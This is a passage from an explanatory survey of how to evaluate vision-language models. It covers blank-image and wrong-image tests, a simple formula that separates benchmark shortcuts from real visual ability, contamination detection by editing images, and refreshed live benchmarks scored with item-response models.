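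Changing the image is a more direct test. *Seeing without Looking* (Lan, Walter and colleagues, 2026) removed the images from three benchmarks, including POPE, which asks whether an object is present. The scores of all seven open models fell nearly to chance, so the models had been using the images. But they didn't need much detail. Deleting a random 75% of the image vectors lowered two of the models' POPE scores by only about three points. When the researchers replaced the object each question asked about with an unrelated one, six of the models still reported the original object in 27% to 63% of the pictures. The models probably inferred many of these answers from the surrounding scene.

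Testing a model with blank images can also mislead, because its answers can depend on a picture without matching what the picture shows. In *See, Think, Use*, Ding, Qi and colleagues (2026) replaced Vo and colleagues' altered pictures, such as animals with an extra leg, with plain grey. This changed 94.6% of Qwen3-VL-8B's answers, so the model seemed to rely on the pictures. They then had the model draw a box around each item it counted in the altered pictures and the originals. When the number of boxes differed between the two versions, the model's answer differed only 10.9% of the time. The model gave the usual number for 75.9% of the altered pictures when it had the image and 16.6% when it had no image. So the pictures affected the answers mainly by prompting the model to give the usual number.

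### Separating lost shortcuts from lost vision

A shortcut that works on a benchmark can fail on users' pictures. Someone who photographs a rash usually doesn't supply a written medical history and four answer choices, and the right answer may well be that nothing is wrong. If a model scores 70% on a benchmark and 60% on users' photos, it may be worse at seeing the new photos, or it may see them just as well but be unable to use its shortcuts on them.

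As a simple model, let s be the share of questions that the model can answer without the image, and v the share of the others that it can answer with it. Then

accuracy = s + (1 − s) × v

Two very different changes can produce the same drop:

| Data | Without image (s) | With image | Share of the rest solved by seeing (v) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 40% | 70% | 50% |
| Users' photos, shortcuts lost | 20% | 60% | 50% |
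| Users' photos, vision lost | 40% | 60% | 33% |

In the second row, the model sees as well as before, so a better vision encoder would be the wrong fix for the drop. In the third row, the shortcuts still work, but the model gets less information from the images.

A developer can tell these cases apart by asking every question three times, once with the right image, once with a wrong image and once with no image. Doing this on both the old benchmark and new photos gives six scores. Both sets should use the same answer format, because a model is more likely to guess correctly when it has four options than when the question is open.

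The wrong image is necessary because a missing image is itself an unfamiliar input. The model may refuse to answer, which would make its shortcuts look weaker than they are. A wrong image keeps the input in its usual form but doesn't support the answer. *Learning to Look* (2026) instead reduces the problem by replacing the image vectors with placeholders, which keeps the input's length and layout the same.

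A wrong image of the same kind, such as another patient's X-ray, makes a harder test than a holiday photo, but it may happen to show what the question asks about. Ahmed and colleagues found only two likely cases of this among 3,000 pairs. However, their two annotators disagreed about 46 of 140 replies to wrong images of the same kind, compared with 13 of 140 replies to blank images.

Wang (2026), in *From Reward Signal to Visual Utility*, used all three conditions on 2,000 medical questions, before and after fine-tuning a small Qwen model:

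| Model | Right image | No image | Wrong image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 51.7% | 36.5% | 31.3% |
| After fine-tuning | 52.8% | 36.2% | 34.6% |

The right image's advantage over no image grew from 15.3 to 16.6 points, but its advantage over a wrong image shrank from 20.5 to 18.3. A developer with only one of these comparisons could conclude that the model had come to rely more on images, or less, depending on which comparison it was. Both changes are small enough to be uncertain.

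Wang also recorded, for each question, which of the three versions the model got right. Before fine-tuning, the model answered 17.6% of the questions correctly only with the right image, and 17.0% correctly in all three versions. The questions it got right in all three may include some where it used the image but didn't need it.

The records also show a limit of the formula, which holds only if the correct image never makes an answer worse. On 8.6% of the questions, the model answered correctly with the wrong image but incorrectly with the correct one. Some of these cases are lucky guesses, but images can mislead models systematically. In *Decodable Is Not Grounded* (2026), Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 31% of questions about depth correctly with the real image and 45% with a grey one. That model was using the picture but drawing the wrong conclusion from it, which accuracy alone would not reveal.

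Developers can also train a model to detect a missing or mismatched image. Ahmed and colleagues did this with ten models. Before training, the models answered 45% to 88% of questions without the right image as if the evidence were there. After training, they did so for 3% to 18%. However, in four training runs of one model, it also declined to answer between 3.5% and 25% of questions that had the right image.

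### Checking whether a model has memorised the test

Contamination, where a model has been trained on the test questions, is a shortcut that can stop working completely on new pictures. Park, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Contamination Detection for VLMs using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbations*, trained two open models on benchmark questions so that they would know which versions were contaminated. They then edited the images to change the right answer, for example by replacing a speed limit of 35 with 45, so a model that had memorised "35" would be wrong.

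On the benchmark MMStar, the clean version of Qwen2-VL-7B scored 62.0% on the original questions and 78.2% on the edited ones. After three training passes through the test questions, the model scored 99.0% on the originals and 56.0% on the edited ones. All the contaminated versions did worse on the edited questions than on the originals, while both clean models did better.

An older method of detecting contamination, testing whether a model has improved on the questions without their images, proved unreliable. One contaminated version of LLaVA rose from 37.8% to 50.7% with images but fell from 19.4% to 8.7% without them, so this method would have missed the contamination.

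Park and colleagues' method also has limits. Only 478 of MMStar's 1,500 questions remained after editing and filtering. The remaining edited questions were also easier than the originals for clean models, so a model that had memorised only a few answers might still score higher on the edited set and go undetected. Companies' models may have been trained on a test question once among billions of documents, which is much weaker exposure than three passes through the whole test.

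### Benchmarks with new questions

Questions written after a model's training cut-off avoid most contamination. *LiveXiv* (Shabtay, Maia Polo and colleagues, 2024) turned figures and tables from recent scientific papers into multiple-choice questions. GPT-4o wrote the questions, a text-only model tried them without the images, and Claude checked the answers. The first edition had 16,328 questions from 250 papers.

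LiveXiv removed about 30% of its draft questions because a text-only model consistently answered them correctly. These questions were new, so newness alone doesn't prevent models from answering without using the image. Some models ranked much lower on LiveXiv than on older tests of charts and documents. Contamination of the older tests may explain this, but the questions also differed in subject and style.

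Each edition can also differ in difficulty. To avoid rerunning every model each time, Shabtay and colleagues use a formula from educational testing:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

Here θ is the model's skill and β is the question's difficulty. A model with a skill of 1 gets 73% of questions with difficulty 0 right, but only 62% of questions with difficulty 0.5, so its score drops 11 points even though the model is the same. The researchers rerun three to five models on each new edition, then use the results to estimate the edition's difficulty and predict the other models' scores. When choosing which models to rerun, they assume that the new questions are about as hard as the old ones. They report that difficulty stayed stable across their editions, but this might not be true of other benchmarks.

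In *MMBench-Live*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) rebuilt an older benchmark with 5,900 new questions in one or two hours for about $30. In manual checks, 96% of the answers in the key were correct, so even a perfect model would lose about four points. Six models ranked similarly overall on the old and new versions, with a rank correlation of 0.83. For individual tasks the correlation was only 0.43, so a change in a model's score for one skill may reflect the new questions more than the model.

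The tools used to build an edition can also affect which model ranks first. Qwen2.5-VL-7B ranked first in the main edition with 83.1%, ahead of Qwen3-VL-8B with 80.4%. When Liu and colleagues replaced the GPT models in their software with Qwen models, Qwen3-VL-8B ranked first with 82.5% and Qwen2.5-VL-7B fell to third.

A test for memorisation compared a model's confidence on each question with its confidence on a reworded version. The average gap was 0.0118 on the old benchmark and 0.0060 on the new one. The model was older than the new questions, so it couldn't have memorised them. About half of the gap on the old benchmark may therefore not come from memorisation.

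*LiveK12Bench* (2026) compares school exams from before and after models' training cut-offs. A lower score on the newer exams could be a sign that the older ones were contaminated, but it could also mean that the newer ones were harder. Including a model whose training ended before both sets would help separate these explanations, because it can't have memorised either set. If that model loses five points on the newer exams and a more recent model loses twelve, difficulty probably explains about five of the twelve, and the other seven may come from contamination.
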